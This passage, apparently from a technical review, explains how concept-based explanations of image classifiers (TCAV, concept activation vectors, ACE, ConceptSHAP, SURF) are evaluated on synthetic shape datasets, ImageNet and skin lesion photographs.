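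ICS is clearly more stable in this layer, but its size depends heavily on the baseline used to represent missing information. With different baselines, the contrast for "dog" is 0.75, 0.17 or 0.05. The largest values come from subtracting the concept with $\lambda=100$, and Schrouff and colleagues warn that a large enough $\lambda$ makes every direction look relevant. ICS is also weak in earlier layers. In the third of the network's four blocks, its contrast for the three objects was between 0.06 and 0.09. The medians of the sign-based score were nearer to their ideal, at 0.37 to 0.70, but had very wide intervals. This weakness is partly because large layers need many example images to determine the direction of a CAV. When Schrouff and colleagues cut the number of examples per activation on BARS from 30 to 0.1, the contrast for ICS fell from 45% to 15%.

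Other revisions of TCAV followed. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) proposes a score for single images and introduces two benchmark datasets. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) also combines CAVs with Integrated Gradients, and adds a map of where in the image the network detects the concept. In the paper's own controlled experiment, its score agreed with the ground truth better than TCAV's did. The Visual-TCAV score keeps only positive contributions, so it can't show that a concept counts against a class.

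Schrouff and colleagues also tested whether such scores help people. They asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures as a zebra. Participants were right 69% of the time without explanations, 65% with global explanations, and 82% with both global and local explanations. The global scores were faithful to the network but did not by themselves help participants predict its labels. However, the task suited local explanations because participants were judging individual pictures, many of them deliberately odd.

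### Real photographs inside BAM

The ground truth is less certain in BAM than in BARS. Schrouff and colleagues recoloured the bars in BARS and measured how little the colour mattered, but for BAM they relied on accuracies reported by Yang and Kim. Some of those accuracies are uninformative. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the object network had to score about 10% on empty scenes, however strongly the scenery affected its output. The network recognised objects slightly better when grey replaced the scene, which suggests that the scenery had some effect, if only as a distraction. An ideal score of exactly 0.5 or 0 for "bedroom" in the object network is therefore an assumption.

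The photographs also leave open which features the network responds to. A bamboo forest is green and full of vertical lines, and a cut-out dog has fur but also a sharp outline and lighting that doesn't match the room. The labels identify the scene and object in each image but do not show whether the network recognises bamboo or just the colour green, and a CAV trained on pictures of bamboo forests could point to either. Yang and Kim removed scenes that already contained one of their ten objects, but did not control for the lamps, windows and furniture in the remaining scenes.

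This does little harm to the ranking for which Yang and Kim designed BAM, because the scene as a whole surely matters more to the scene network than to the object network. It matters when someone uses BAM to judge the size of a score or to claim that a method has found the right concept. The size, at least, can be measured by recording the network's output on the same room with and without the object, as Goyal and colleagues did. The same procedure would work for every pair of object and scene in BAM.

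## The Elements dataset and the meaning of concept vectors

We can't determine from BAM's photographs what a CAV for "bamboo forest" represents. Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a dataset of drawn shapes in which a program sets colour, shape and texture separately. They used it to test what CAVs represent, repeated many of the tests on ImageNet, and then applied their findings to photographs of skin lesions.

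### Striped triangles and other classes

An Elements image is 256 pixels across and contains four objects. Each object has seven properties: colour, brightness, size, shape, texture, position and texture shift, which moves the pattern slightly within the object. The standard version has six colours, five shapes and three textures (solid, spots and stripes). A simple version has three colours, four shapes and the same textures. Every combination of two or three concepts of different kinds is a class, for example "striped triangles" or "spotted cyan triangles". The simple version therefore has 69 classes (33 pairs and 36 triples). An image belongs to every class that any of its objects fits, so a blue striped triangle puts it in four classes.

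The network can't recognise striped triangles by detecting stripes and triangles separately, because an image with a striped square and a solid triangle contains both. It has to detect whether the stripes and the triangular shape belong to the same object.

Nicolson and colleagues wanted a dataset that could help answer three questions:

1. Does the network represent the concept?
2. Does it use the concept for its prediction?
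3. How does it represent concepts that are correlated?

They considered BAM's real photographs unsuitable for the second and third questions. CLEVR could help with all three, but rendering an image takes about 4 seconds, compared with 0.004 seconds for Elements. Other sets of drawn shapes show only one large object per image or contain far fewer different images.

Answering the second question requires ground truth about the network as well as the labels. Nicolson and colleagues argue that Elements provides this because every combination of concepts is a class, so a network can reach high accuracy only if it distinguishes the concepts in its last layer. Their small convolutional network classified 99.98% of new images correctly, so it must have learned to distinguish colours, shapes and textures. But this mainly answers the first question, because a perfectly accurate network can still rely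 somewhat on an irrelevant colour, as the network with the score $2s+c$ showed.

To train a CAV for "red", they used images with four red objects of random shapes and textures as positive examples and random Elements images as negative ones. They trained 30 CAVs per concept, each with different negative images, and compared the TCAV scores with the average score of random CAVs, which they call the null.

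### Consistency across layers

A CAV belongs to one layer, but people usually want to know about the whole network. Let $f$ be the part of the network between an earlier layer $l_1$ and a later layer $l_2$, so that $a_2=f(a_1)$. Two concept vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if, for every image,

$$f(a_1+v_1)=a_2+v_2 .$$

In other words, a push along $v_1$ in the earlier layer has to arrive in the later layer as exactly a push along $v_2$. The consistency error is the distance by which it misses:

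$$\epsilon=\lVert f(a_1+v_1)-(a_2+v_2)\rVert .$$

Nicolson and colleagues prove that the error can be zero for all activations only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with period $v_1$. Ordinary networks are unlikely to have this form. Many contain ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Lowering the input to such a unit from 3 to 2 lowers the output by 1, but lowering it from −2 to −3 changes nothing, so no single $v_2$ can match the effect in both cases.

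The measurements agree with the proof. For "striped" in a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues searched for the $v_2$ with the smallest error, and even that error was above zero. Ordinary CAVs had a larger error, and CAVs trained on random images had the largest. CAVs from different layers therefore have something in common but are not equivalent. Pictures generated to match the CAV for "car" contain box-like shapes in earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars in later ones, which suggests how the CAVs differ.

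Exact consistency is a very strict requirement, though, and failing it need not change any explanation. More useful in practice is whether the TCAV scores of different layers point the same way. For one concept and one class, let $p$ be the share of layers in which the TCAV score is above the null, counting only layers with a significant score. The layer consistency score is

$$S=|2(p-0.5)| .$$

It is 1 if all layers agree on whether the concept counts for or against the class, and 0 if they are evenly split. If six of eight layers agree, it is 0.5.

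| | Elements (simple version) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small convolutional network | ResNet-50 |
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean layer consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs with a score of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
| Pairs with a score of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

A mean of 0.841 corresponds to 92% of layers on the majority side, and 0.868 to 93%. Layers usually agree, but someone who tests a single layer has a real chance of picking one that disagrees with the majority. The figures don't show that ImageNet networks are more consistent, because the Elements average covers every class and concept of the simple version, the ImageNet average covers 6 classes and 16 concepts that the researchers selected, and the two networks have different numbers of layers.

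Agreement between layers also doesn't make an explanation correct, and only Elements offers a way to check. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in both layers, so the CAVs looked sound. A cross can't be a square, so the positive influence makes no sense if the network follows the class definition. On ImageNet, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer and no clear influence in earlier ones, and nobody knows which layer is right. Nicolson (2024) says in his doctoral thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, that it remains open which layer to use and how to combine the sensitivities of several layers into one for the network.

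He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, try to remove this disagreement between layers. They compress the CAVs from all layers to the same length and train a model to bring CAVs for the same concept closer together. They then merge these CAVs into one vector and translate it back into each layer. On three ImageNet networks, the scores varied much less between layers. For "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogleNet, the standard deviation fell from 0.218 to 0.019.

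This is weak evidence of a better explanation, because the training procedure directly penalises differences between the layers' scores. If a network's layers respond differently to a concept, the method will hide the difference. He and colleagues report that irrelevant concepts no longer get inflated scores, and they count "zigzagged" as irrelevant to zebras. Yet in their results for ResNet50V2, "zigzagged" and "striped" both average 0.597 after the correction, and in MobileNetV2 "zigzagged" scores slightly higher. A test on Elements would show whether the merged vector gives "cross" the right sign for "solid red squares".

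### Red and triangle

The label of a CAV comes from its probe dataset, but the vector may also contain other concepts. Nicolson and colleagues call the CAV $v_1$ of one concept entangled with a second concept if

$$a_2^{+}\cdot v_1>a_2^{-}\cdot v_1$$

for all activations $a_2^{+}$ of images with the second concept and $a_2^{-}$ of images without it. The vector for "red" is entangled with "triangle", for example, if images of triangles always lie further along it than other images do. In practice, the researchers measured entanglement by the cosine similarity of two CAVs, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

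They trained a network on each of three versions of the simple dataset, which differ only in how closely red and triangle go together:

| Version | Permitted objects | Similarity of the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | All combinations of colour, shape and texture | No positive association |
| E2 | Only triangles can be red, but triangles can have any colour | Small and positive |
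| E3 | All triangles are red, and nothing else is | Almost as high as the similarity of repeated CAVs for one concept |

The vectors thus reflect the correlation in the training images. In E3, every red object is a triangle and every triangle is red, so no method could separate the two concepts by studying how the network treats these objects.

Concepts that exclude each other had vectors with negative cosine similarities, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". The way some researchers compute CAVs can account for this. In this variant, which *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* describes, they subtract the average activations of random images from those of the concept images. If red, green and blue are equally common, the average for random images is roughly the average of the three colours, and the three difference vectors add up to zero. If these vectors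 are also equally long and equally far apart, the cosine similarity of any two is −1/2, and with six colours it would be −1/5. This fits the finding that negative similarities were weaker in the standard version of the dataset, which has more colours.

Entanglement also affected the TCAV scores. The label "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and shape. In E1, only these two concepts had high scores across several layers. In E2, red also had a high score. Because TCAV counts only the signs of the directional derivatives, even a slight tilt of the vector for "red" towards "triangle" could be enough to raise its score.

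### Does the network use red?

The high score for red is misleading only if the network ignores red. Of 5,000 test images for E2, 2,374 contained a striped triangle, and the network recognised all of them. Nicolson and colleagues conclude from this that the network probably doesn't use red to recognise striped triangles.

The argument rules out a network that requires striped triangles to be red, since triangles in E2 can also be blue or green and such a network would have missed many of them. But it doesn't rule out a network that uses red as extra evidence. Every red object in E2 is a triangle, so inferring a triangle from red would never cause an error there, and colour may even be easier to detect than shape.

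Let $t$, $s$ and $r$ be 1 if an object is a triangle, striped or red, respectively, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network answers "striped triangle" whenever an object scores more than 3. The table compares three such networks.

| Object | Occurs in E2 | Ignores red: $2t+2s$ | Red as extra evidence: $2t+2s+r$ | Red as a substitute: $2\max(t,r)+2s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue striped triangle | Yes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
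| Red striped triangle | Yes | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Blue solid triangle | Yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red solid triangle | Yes | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Blue striped square | Yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red striped square | No | 2 | 3 | 4 |

All three networks answer correctly on every object in E2, so their error counts are the same. Changing an object's colour reveals how they differ. Redrawing a red striped triangle in blue, with nothing else changed, lowers the score of the network that uses red as extra evidence from 5 to 4 and leaves the other two scores unchanged. Exposing the network that accepts red as a substitute also requires colouring a blue striped square red. That network's score then rises from 2 to 4 and its answer becomes wrong.

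This second test has to record the score as well as the answer, because a network that uses red as extra evidence still classifies the red square correctly. Red squares are also new to a network trained on E2, so some of the change in score might be due to novelty. Colouring the square cyan, which is just as unfamiliar in this version, would show how much. The average change in score over many images, measured before the network converts its scores into probabilities, would be the causal concept effect of red on "striped triangles". Elements could supply the images in seconds.

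Until someone runs the test, the high score for red may be because the vector for "red" partly means "triangle", because the network uses red, or both. The correlation that mixes "triangle" into the vector could also encourage the network to use red. In his thesis, Nicolson makes a related point about all gradient-based methods. A gradient measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in a feature, not how much the network used that feature.

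Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, propose to separate entangled CAVs after training. They learn the vectors for all concepts together and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAV}}+\alpha\lVert CC^{\top}-I\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAV}}$ measures how well the vectors fit their concepts, each row of $C$ is one CAV and $I$ is the identity matrix. The second term is zero when all the vectors are at right angles, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The researchers tested this on CelebA, where concepts such as "beard" and "necktie" occur together, and on a version of FunnyBirds in which 70% of the birds with a given beak also had a particular tail. The vectors ended up almost exactly at right angles and separated images with and without the concepts nearly as well as before.

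Their method addresses only the first explanation. It changes the vectors but not the network, so a network that uses red will continue to use it. Concept vectors also should not always be perpendicular. In E3, the training images do not require the network to distinguish red from triangle, and perpendicular vectors would suggest a distinction that it may not make. The penalty would also remove the negative similarity between "red" and "blue", which reflects how the network represents colours.

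### Striped triangles on the left

The third property Nicolson and colleagues studied is whether a CAV depends on where the concept appears. They call a CAV spatially dependent if images with the concept in one place always lie further along the vector than images with the same concept in another place. For example, a CAV for "stripes" could actually represent "stripes on the left".

In a convolutional network, it is possible to check this by looking at the vector itself. The activations of a layer form a grid of height $H$ and width $W$, with $D$ numbers at each position, and a CAV has one entry for each of these numbers. The spatial norm at position $(i,j)$ is the length of the part of the CAV that belongs there:

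$$\lVert v_{ij}\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{D}v_{ijd}^{2}} .$$

The directional derivative is a sum over positions, $\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\cdot v_{ij}$, where $g_{ij}$ is the gradient at position $(i,j)$ and $v_{ij}$ is the concept vector's component there. If the norm of $v_{ij}$ is close to zero, that part of the image can contribute very little to the TCAV score. The average of the entries of $v_{ij}$ would be less informative than the norm, because large positive and negative entries could cancel out and hide an important region.

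The spatial norms were even when the positive examples had red objects all over the image, and higher on the left when the red objects were only there. Objects in photographs are harder to move, so for ImageNet the researchers greyed out the middle or the edges of the pictures and got a similar result. The even pattern appears only on average. Each CAV for "striped" in the ImageNet network had an uneven pattern, which changed with the random negative images and disappeared in the average over 30 CAVs. A single CAV may therefore favour some positions by chance.

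Nicolson and colleagues then used spatial dependence to test whether a network was sensitive to position. They added classes such as "striped triangles on the left" to Elements, so the network had to take position into account. For this class, the scores for "stripes on the left" and "triangle on the left" were high, while those for "stripes on the right" and "triangle on the right" were often no different from the null. The CAV scores therefore correctly reflected the network's sensitivity to position. A vision transformer, which has no simple grid of this kind, showed the same tendency more weakly in a preliminary test.

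On ImageNet, the scores of some classes, such as "anemone fish", also depended on whether the concept was in the middle or at the edges of the picture. No class definition exists to confirm such a result. Greying out half a picture also removes surroundings that may matter to the network, so the two vectors may differ in more than position.

### Skin lesions

Nicolson and colleagues reviewed papers that used CAVs in medical imaging and computer vision, and found that almost none had checked for these three properties. They picked one of the papers, on skin cancer, and set up a similar experiment because its images were not public. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma on the ISIC 2019 collection of skin lesion photographs, where it reached an AUC of 0.91. They took concept images from Derm7pt, in which experts have labelled clinical features such as streaks and blood vessel patterns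 as regular, irregular or absent. They labelled three possible confounders themselves: rulers, dark corners and dark borders.

| Concepts | Negative examples | Accuracy of the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Random lesion images | 50–65% |
| Clinical | Images in which the feature is absent | 60–75% |
| Possible confounders | Random lesion images | 80–90% |

Many of the clinical CAVs in the first row barely detected their concepts, since an accuracy of 50% is chance. Many would still have passed the cutoff in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020), which left out concepts with an accuracy below 55% in one of its two sets of images.

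The TCAV scores still looked convincing. Irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Many scores were consistent across layers, and the scores changed little between the two kinds of negative examples. This should raise suspicion, because vectors that hardly detect a concept produced the same sensible scores as better ones. Irregular features are more common in melanomas, so a vector for "irregular streaks" may partly point to melanoma in general. It would then get a high score whether or not the network uses streaks.

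Another problem is that CAVs for opposite concepts can be similar. Regular and irregular vascular structures are opposites, so their vectors should be dissimilar. But with "absent" images as negative examples, the vector for regular vascular structures had a positive similarity (0.11) only with the vector for irregular ones. With random negative examples, the pattern disappeared. Nicolson and colleagues think the shared negative images were responsible, and the calculation for the three colours shows how they could be. Suppose the averages for regular, irregular and absent are equally far apart. Subtracting the average of all three from the regular and irregular averages gives vectors with a similarity of −1/2, as it did for the colours. Subtracting the "absent" average instead gives a similarity of +1/2, because both vectors now point away from "absent". A vector meant for "irregular" may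 then mostly represent the presence of vascular structures. Using regular structures as the negative examples for irregular ones would make the contrast explicit.

The researchers concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could produce meaningful TCAV scores. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) likewise found that explanations can change greatly with the probe dataset.

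The confounders were easier to represent. As expected, spatial norms were high in the centre for clinical features, where the lesion is, and in the corners for dark corners. But the norms for dark borders were high only at the top. Nicolson and colleagues flipped the example images at random to remove any preference for one side, which raised the accuracy of the CAVs but barely changed this pattern. They found weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners. The result for rulers was unclear, because their influence was positive in layer 3.4 and negative in layer 4.2.

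This contradiction may be less serious than it looks. Layer 4.2 is the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, and the same researchers excluded it from their ImageNet experiments because each CAV can only score 0 or 1 there. It would also be easy to test the confounders without CAVs, by blackening the corners of a photograph or adding a ruler beside the lesion and then recording the network's output.

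Clinical features are much harder to edit. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model that generates lesions from seven clinical features. They raised one feature from 0 to 1 while keeping the other six and the starting noise fixed, and recorded how a classifier's output changed. To test this audit, they trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one of four known features, using pairs of images that differed in that feature but were similar in the rest. The audit identified the right feature for all 16. TCAV did so for 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 networks and none of the four vision transformers, so its failures may have more to do with the type of network than with the features.

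An earlier test in the same study shows how a shared labelling error can make TCAV look more accurate than it is. Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier on images with high and low scores for blue-whitish veil, a bluish haze over a lesion. These scores were close to zero for almost all images, and the two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in vascular structures. The audit found that vascular structures affected this classifier much more than veil did. TCAV passed the test by identifying veil, but its concept images were chosen using the same scores as the training labels.

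The audit cannot isolate a single feature either. When Rahman and colleagues raised the setting for pigmentation, a separate network that scores clinical features scored pigmentation 3.2 standard deviations higher and blue-whitish veil 7.2 higher. A classifier that responds to this setting is therefore responding to both changes, and possibly to others that nobody measured.

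## Recovering concepts from images of simple shapes

In the Elements tests, Nicolson and colleagues chose each concept and supplied pictures of it. Concept discovery methods instead find concepts using only a trained network and some images. *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a 2022 review, divides these methods into those that cluster activations and those that factorise them.

### Clusters and factors

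*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which explains one class at a time. ACE cuts about 50 images of the class into segments at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It stretches each segment to the network's full input size and computes the network's activations for it in a late layer. K-means clustering then sorts the segments into a chosen number of groups with similar activations, and ACE drops segments far from the centre of their group. The remaining segments in each group serve as the concept examples for an ordinary TCAV score. The stretching is a weakness, because a small piece of tyre enlarged to fill the image may not resemble anything in the training images.

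Clustering puts each segment in exactly one group, whereas factorisation allows several concepts at the same place. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, work this out for ICE. Let $Z$ be a table of activations with one row for each position in each image and no negative entries. ICE looks for two smaller tables, also without negative entries, that minimise

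$$\lVert Z-H^{\top}U\rVert_F^2 .$$

Each row $u_i$ of $U$ is a concept direction, and $H$ records how much of each concept is present at each position. If the layer feeds into an average over positions and then a linear output with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the class output is approximately

$$b+\sum_i \bar H_i(x)\,(u_i\cdot w),$$

where $\bar H_i(x)$ is the average amount of concept $i$ in image $x$. A concept with an average amount of 0.5 and a weight $u_i\cdot w$ of 4 adds 2 points to the class.

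Kůr and colleagues also prove a guarantee for methods that can rebuild the activations from the concepts:

$$\mathrm{MCE}\le\mathrm{FE}\le L_g\,\mathrm{RE}.$$

RE is the typical error in the rebuilt activations, and FE is the resulting error in the network's output. MCE is the smallest output error that any function of the concept amounts could achieve. $L_g$ is an upper bound on how much the rest of the network can magnify a change in the activations. A small RE therefore guarantees a small FE unless $L_g$ is very large, but it doesn't guarantee that the concepts are meaningful. In a layer with 512 channels, any 512 perpendicular directions rebuild the activations exactly, even if nobody could name any of them.

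### No answer key for photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE on 100 ImageNet classes. Thirty participants picked the odd one out of six images, and they were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. When participants described a concept in one word, 56% of them on average chose the most common word or a synonym. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

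These results show that the clusters look coherent and that the regions they cover matter to the network, but not that ACE found the network's concepts. For basketball, ACE rated the players' jerseys as more important than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images that the researchers inspected contained a jersey. But the network may be responding to shiny fabric, large numerals or bright colours, and there is no list of its real concepts to check against.

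### Completeness

A set of concepts can also leave out something important, even if each has a high TCAV score. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) therefore measures how much of a classifier's accuracy can be recovered from the concepts alone.

They divide the image into overlapping patches and compare each patch's activations with each concept vector by a dot product, setting values below a threshold to zero. The resulting list of concept scores is $v_c(x)$. A small neural network $g$ learns to turn these scores back into activations, which then pass through the remaining layers $h$ of the original classifier $f$. The completeness of the concepts is

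$$\eta(c_1,\dots,c_m)=\frac{\sup_g P\big[y=\arg\max_{y'}h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\big]-a_r}{P\big[y=\arg\max_{y'}f_{y'}(x)\big]-a_r},$$

where $y$ is the true label, $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing and $\sup_g$ stands for the best possible $g$. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, guessing 50% and the rebuilt version 86%, completeness is $0.36/0.40=0.9$.

The formula compares accuracies rather than individual answers, so a rebuilt version that makes as many mistakes as the classifier has a completeness of 1, even if it makes them on different images.

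To discover concepts, Yeh and colleagues train the concept vectors and $g$ together so that the rebuilt version predicts the labels well. The objective also includes a term that rewards concepts for lying close to their most similar patches and another that penalises them for resembling one another. Without these terms, informative but meaningless directions would score just as well.

ConceptSHAP divides the completeness of the whole set $C$ among its $m$ concepts:

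$$s_i=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{c_i\}}\frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\big[\eta(S\cup\{c_i\})-\eta(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the completeness that concept $i$ adds to a smaller set $S$, and the fraction weights the sets so that the result is an average over all orders of adding the concepts. The table shows the calculation for two concepts, A and B, when the empty set has a completeness of 0.

| What determines the label | $\eta$ of A alone | $\eta$ of B alone | $\eta$ of both | ConceptSHAP of A and B |
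|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of A and B is present (XOR) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| A, which always occurs together with B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| A, which occurs independently of B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |

TCAV can miss the importance of a concept when a class is defined by the XOR of two concepts, A and B. The output is then $A+B-2AB$, where each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its slope with respect to A is $1-2B$, so increasing A raises the output when B is absent and lowers it when B is present. Images of the class contain A or B but not both, and if the two kinds are equally common, the TCAV score for A is 0.5, the same as for a meaningless direction. ConceptSHAP does assign importance to A, but it gives the same scores when both concepts are needed as when either is enough, so these two cases can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

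### Fifteen shapes, five of which matter

Yeh and colleagues tested their method on drawings with up to 15 different shapes. Each shape is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others, at a random position and in a random colour from a set of seven. Every image has 15 yes-or-no labels, which depend only on shapes 1 to 5. Let $z_v$ be 1 if shape $v$ is present and 0 otherwise. One label is $z_3$, another is $z_2$ XOR $z_3$, and a third is true if the image contains both shapes 2 and 3 or both shapes 4 and 5. A good method should return the five relevant shapes and none of the other ten.

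The automatic alignment score treats each concept vector as a detector. The detector answers "present" if any patch $x_t$ of the image has a large enough dot product with the vector, and $\mathrm{Match}(c_k,z_v)$ is the share of images on which its answer agrees with $z_v$. Alignment is the average, over the five relevant shapes, of the best match among the $m$ discovered vectors:

$$\mathrm{Alignment}=\frac15\sum_{v=1}^{5}\max_{k}\,\mathrm{Match}(c_k,z_v).$$

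Twenty graduate students also looked at the ten patches closest to each concept and chose the shape the patches had in common. Each method returned five concepts and had eight raters. The comparison methods were two versions of ACE, plain k-means, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most.

| Method | Relevant shapes identified (of 5) | Answers that match the majority (of 5) | Alignment |
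|---|---|---|---|
| ACE with square patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| ACE with irregular segments | 2.75 | 4.75 | not calculated |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| K-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |

The rivals' alignment scores are worse than they look, because each shape is in half of the images and even a useless detector agrees with $z_v$ about half of the time. A method that found three shapes perfectly and missed the other two would score $(3\times1+2\times0.5)/5=0.8$, which is higher than ACE's score.

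The raters agreed with one another almost as well on ACE's concepts as on those of the best-performing method, even though ACE had found only about three of the five shapes. Such agreement is most of what Ghorbani and colleagues could measure on photographs. It shows that a concept is easy to recognise, but not that the network depends on it or that the set of concepts is complete.

Yeh and colleagues attribute the competing methods' failures to concepts that repeat a shape, mix two shapes, or show an irrelevant one. They also suggest that ACE suffers because TCAV handles relationships such as XOR badly. This can't be the main reason, since each of the five shapes also appears in labels without XOR. ACE did return the same shape twice, and nothing in its procedure prevents this.

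Their own method had an advantage because it learned its concepts from the labels, while PCA and k-means used only activations. K-means still found 3.75 relevant shapes on average, far more than the 1.67 expected from drawing five of the 15 shapes at random, presumably because the network's activations already emphasised the relevant ones. Every method was also given the correct number of concepts, five, which nobody can know for a real classifier.

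The researchers then applied the method to photographs of 50 kinds of animal. It returned 70 concepts, or 53 after they removed near-duplicates, and had higher completeness than competing methods. But the method was trained to maximise completeness, so this is not independent evidence that the concepts are right. The terms that keep concepts coherent needed a weight of 10 instead of 0.1, which suggests that optimisation was harder than on drawings.

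### Kumar and Ahuja's measure of faithfulness

Kumar and Ahuja object to completeness as a measure of faithfulness. A user given a list of concepts and their importances has to work out the network's answer from them, but completeness uses a trained network $g$, which the user never sees, to do this. It also ignores the importances and checks only whether the top class is right, not the outputs for the other classes. ICE's own measure, which rebuilds the activations and passes them through the final layer, ignores the importances too. Kumar and Ahuja also reject tests that delete concepts, because deletion can disturb other concepts and create the unnatural inputs described earlier.

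Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), predicts the network's output with a plain weighted sum:

$$\hat y_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{i,k}\,P(h;V_i)_k ,$$

where $h$ now stands for the activations before the final layer, $P(h;V_i)_k$ is the amount of concept $k$ for class $i$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance. SURF has the same form as the final layer itself. If $w_i$ is that layer's weight vector for class $i$, the output is, apart from the bias,

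$$y_i=h\cdot w_i=\lVert w_i\rVert\left(h\cdot\frac{w_i}{\lVert w_i\rVert}\right),$$

which is an explanation with one concept per class, in the direction of $w_i$ and with importance $\lVert w_i\rVert$. SURF measures the average error in these outputs and, after they have become probabilities $p_i$, the error $\frac12\sum_i|p_i-\hat p_i|$, averaged over images. An error of 0.2 means that a fifth of the probability is on the wrong classes.

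Their randomisation check compares three explanations of a ResNet-50 network trained on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs. The best one consists of the final layer's own weights. The next keeps the directions but has random importances, and the worst is random throughout. Each cell gives the share of images for which the explanation and the network have the same top class, followed by the probability error.

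| Explanation | Completeness measure | ICE's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's own weights | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 |
| Right directions, random importances | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 |
| Random throughout | 97.6%, 0.125 | 3.3%, 0.882 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

Only SURF ranks the three explanations correctly. The completeness measure does worst with the perfect explanation, even though its $g$ only had to pass each class's score through. This looks like a problem with training more than with the measure itself, and a version trained with another loss stayed near 6% throughout. The measure's success with random directions is more damaging, because it suggests that a trained $g$ can recover the answer from meaningless directions.

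The check also favours SURF, which reproduces the final layer exactly by construction. Its probability error is barely lower for an explanation with wrong importances (0.862) than for one that is wrong in every respect (0.883).

Kumar and Ahuja then ran seven methods on the same photographs, with five concepts per class. The newer ones include CDISCO, which uses singular value decomposition, and MCD, which represents a concept by several directions instead of one. HU-MCD adds a segmentation model to MCD. Sparse autoencoders learn many directions, only a few of which are active for any one image.

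| Method | Same top class | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. CRAFT's probability error is about as large as that of a completely random explanation, though it usually gets the top class right. On CelebA faces, MCD reproduced the classifier's outputs best, while ConceptSHAP predicted attributes with 51% accuracy, which is about chance. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts grew.

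The results are poor partly because SURF tests the concepts of a class on images of every class, while most of these methods learn them only from images of that class. Someone who wants to know why a network recognises zebras may not care how well the zebra concepts account for its score on an image of a teapot.

ConceptSHAP ranks near the bottom despite its perfect result on the shapes, but the two tests measure different things. No weighted sum of $z_2$ and $z_3$ equals $z_2$ XOR $z_3$, so a linear measure would penalize a method for naming exactly the right shapes. This may not matter in the final layer, since earlier layers can already have combined the shapes. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that SURF does not apply to intermediate layers, where a method is more likely to find separate shapes.

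### Known rules as well as known concepts

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* also fixes how the concepts combine in its synthetic test of FLUENT. The test has three invented classes with two rules each, and four of its 16 concepts are irrelevant. One rule for the class "Kallow" requires Alorn or Vornex, requires Krad or Zandool, and excludes four other patterns. FLUENT is given the concepts and rules rather than discovering them. It trains a detector for each concept, then picks the rule that best fits the detected concepts and the predicted class, allowing for how often each prediction is wrong.

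The same paper applies FLUENT to photographs of bees, with three groups, four concepts such as "fuzzy body", and one rule per group. The table shows four of the twelve networks.

| Network | Right class, synthetic | Right rule, synthetic | Right class, bees | Right rule, bees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.0% | 69.7% | 91.2% | 87.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 99.3% | 93.7% | 99.7% | 85.8% |
| Vision transformer (DINO) | 99.7% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 84.3% |
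| Swin-B | 99.0% | 94.7% | 99.7% | 98.2% |

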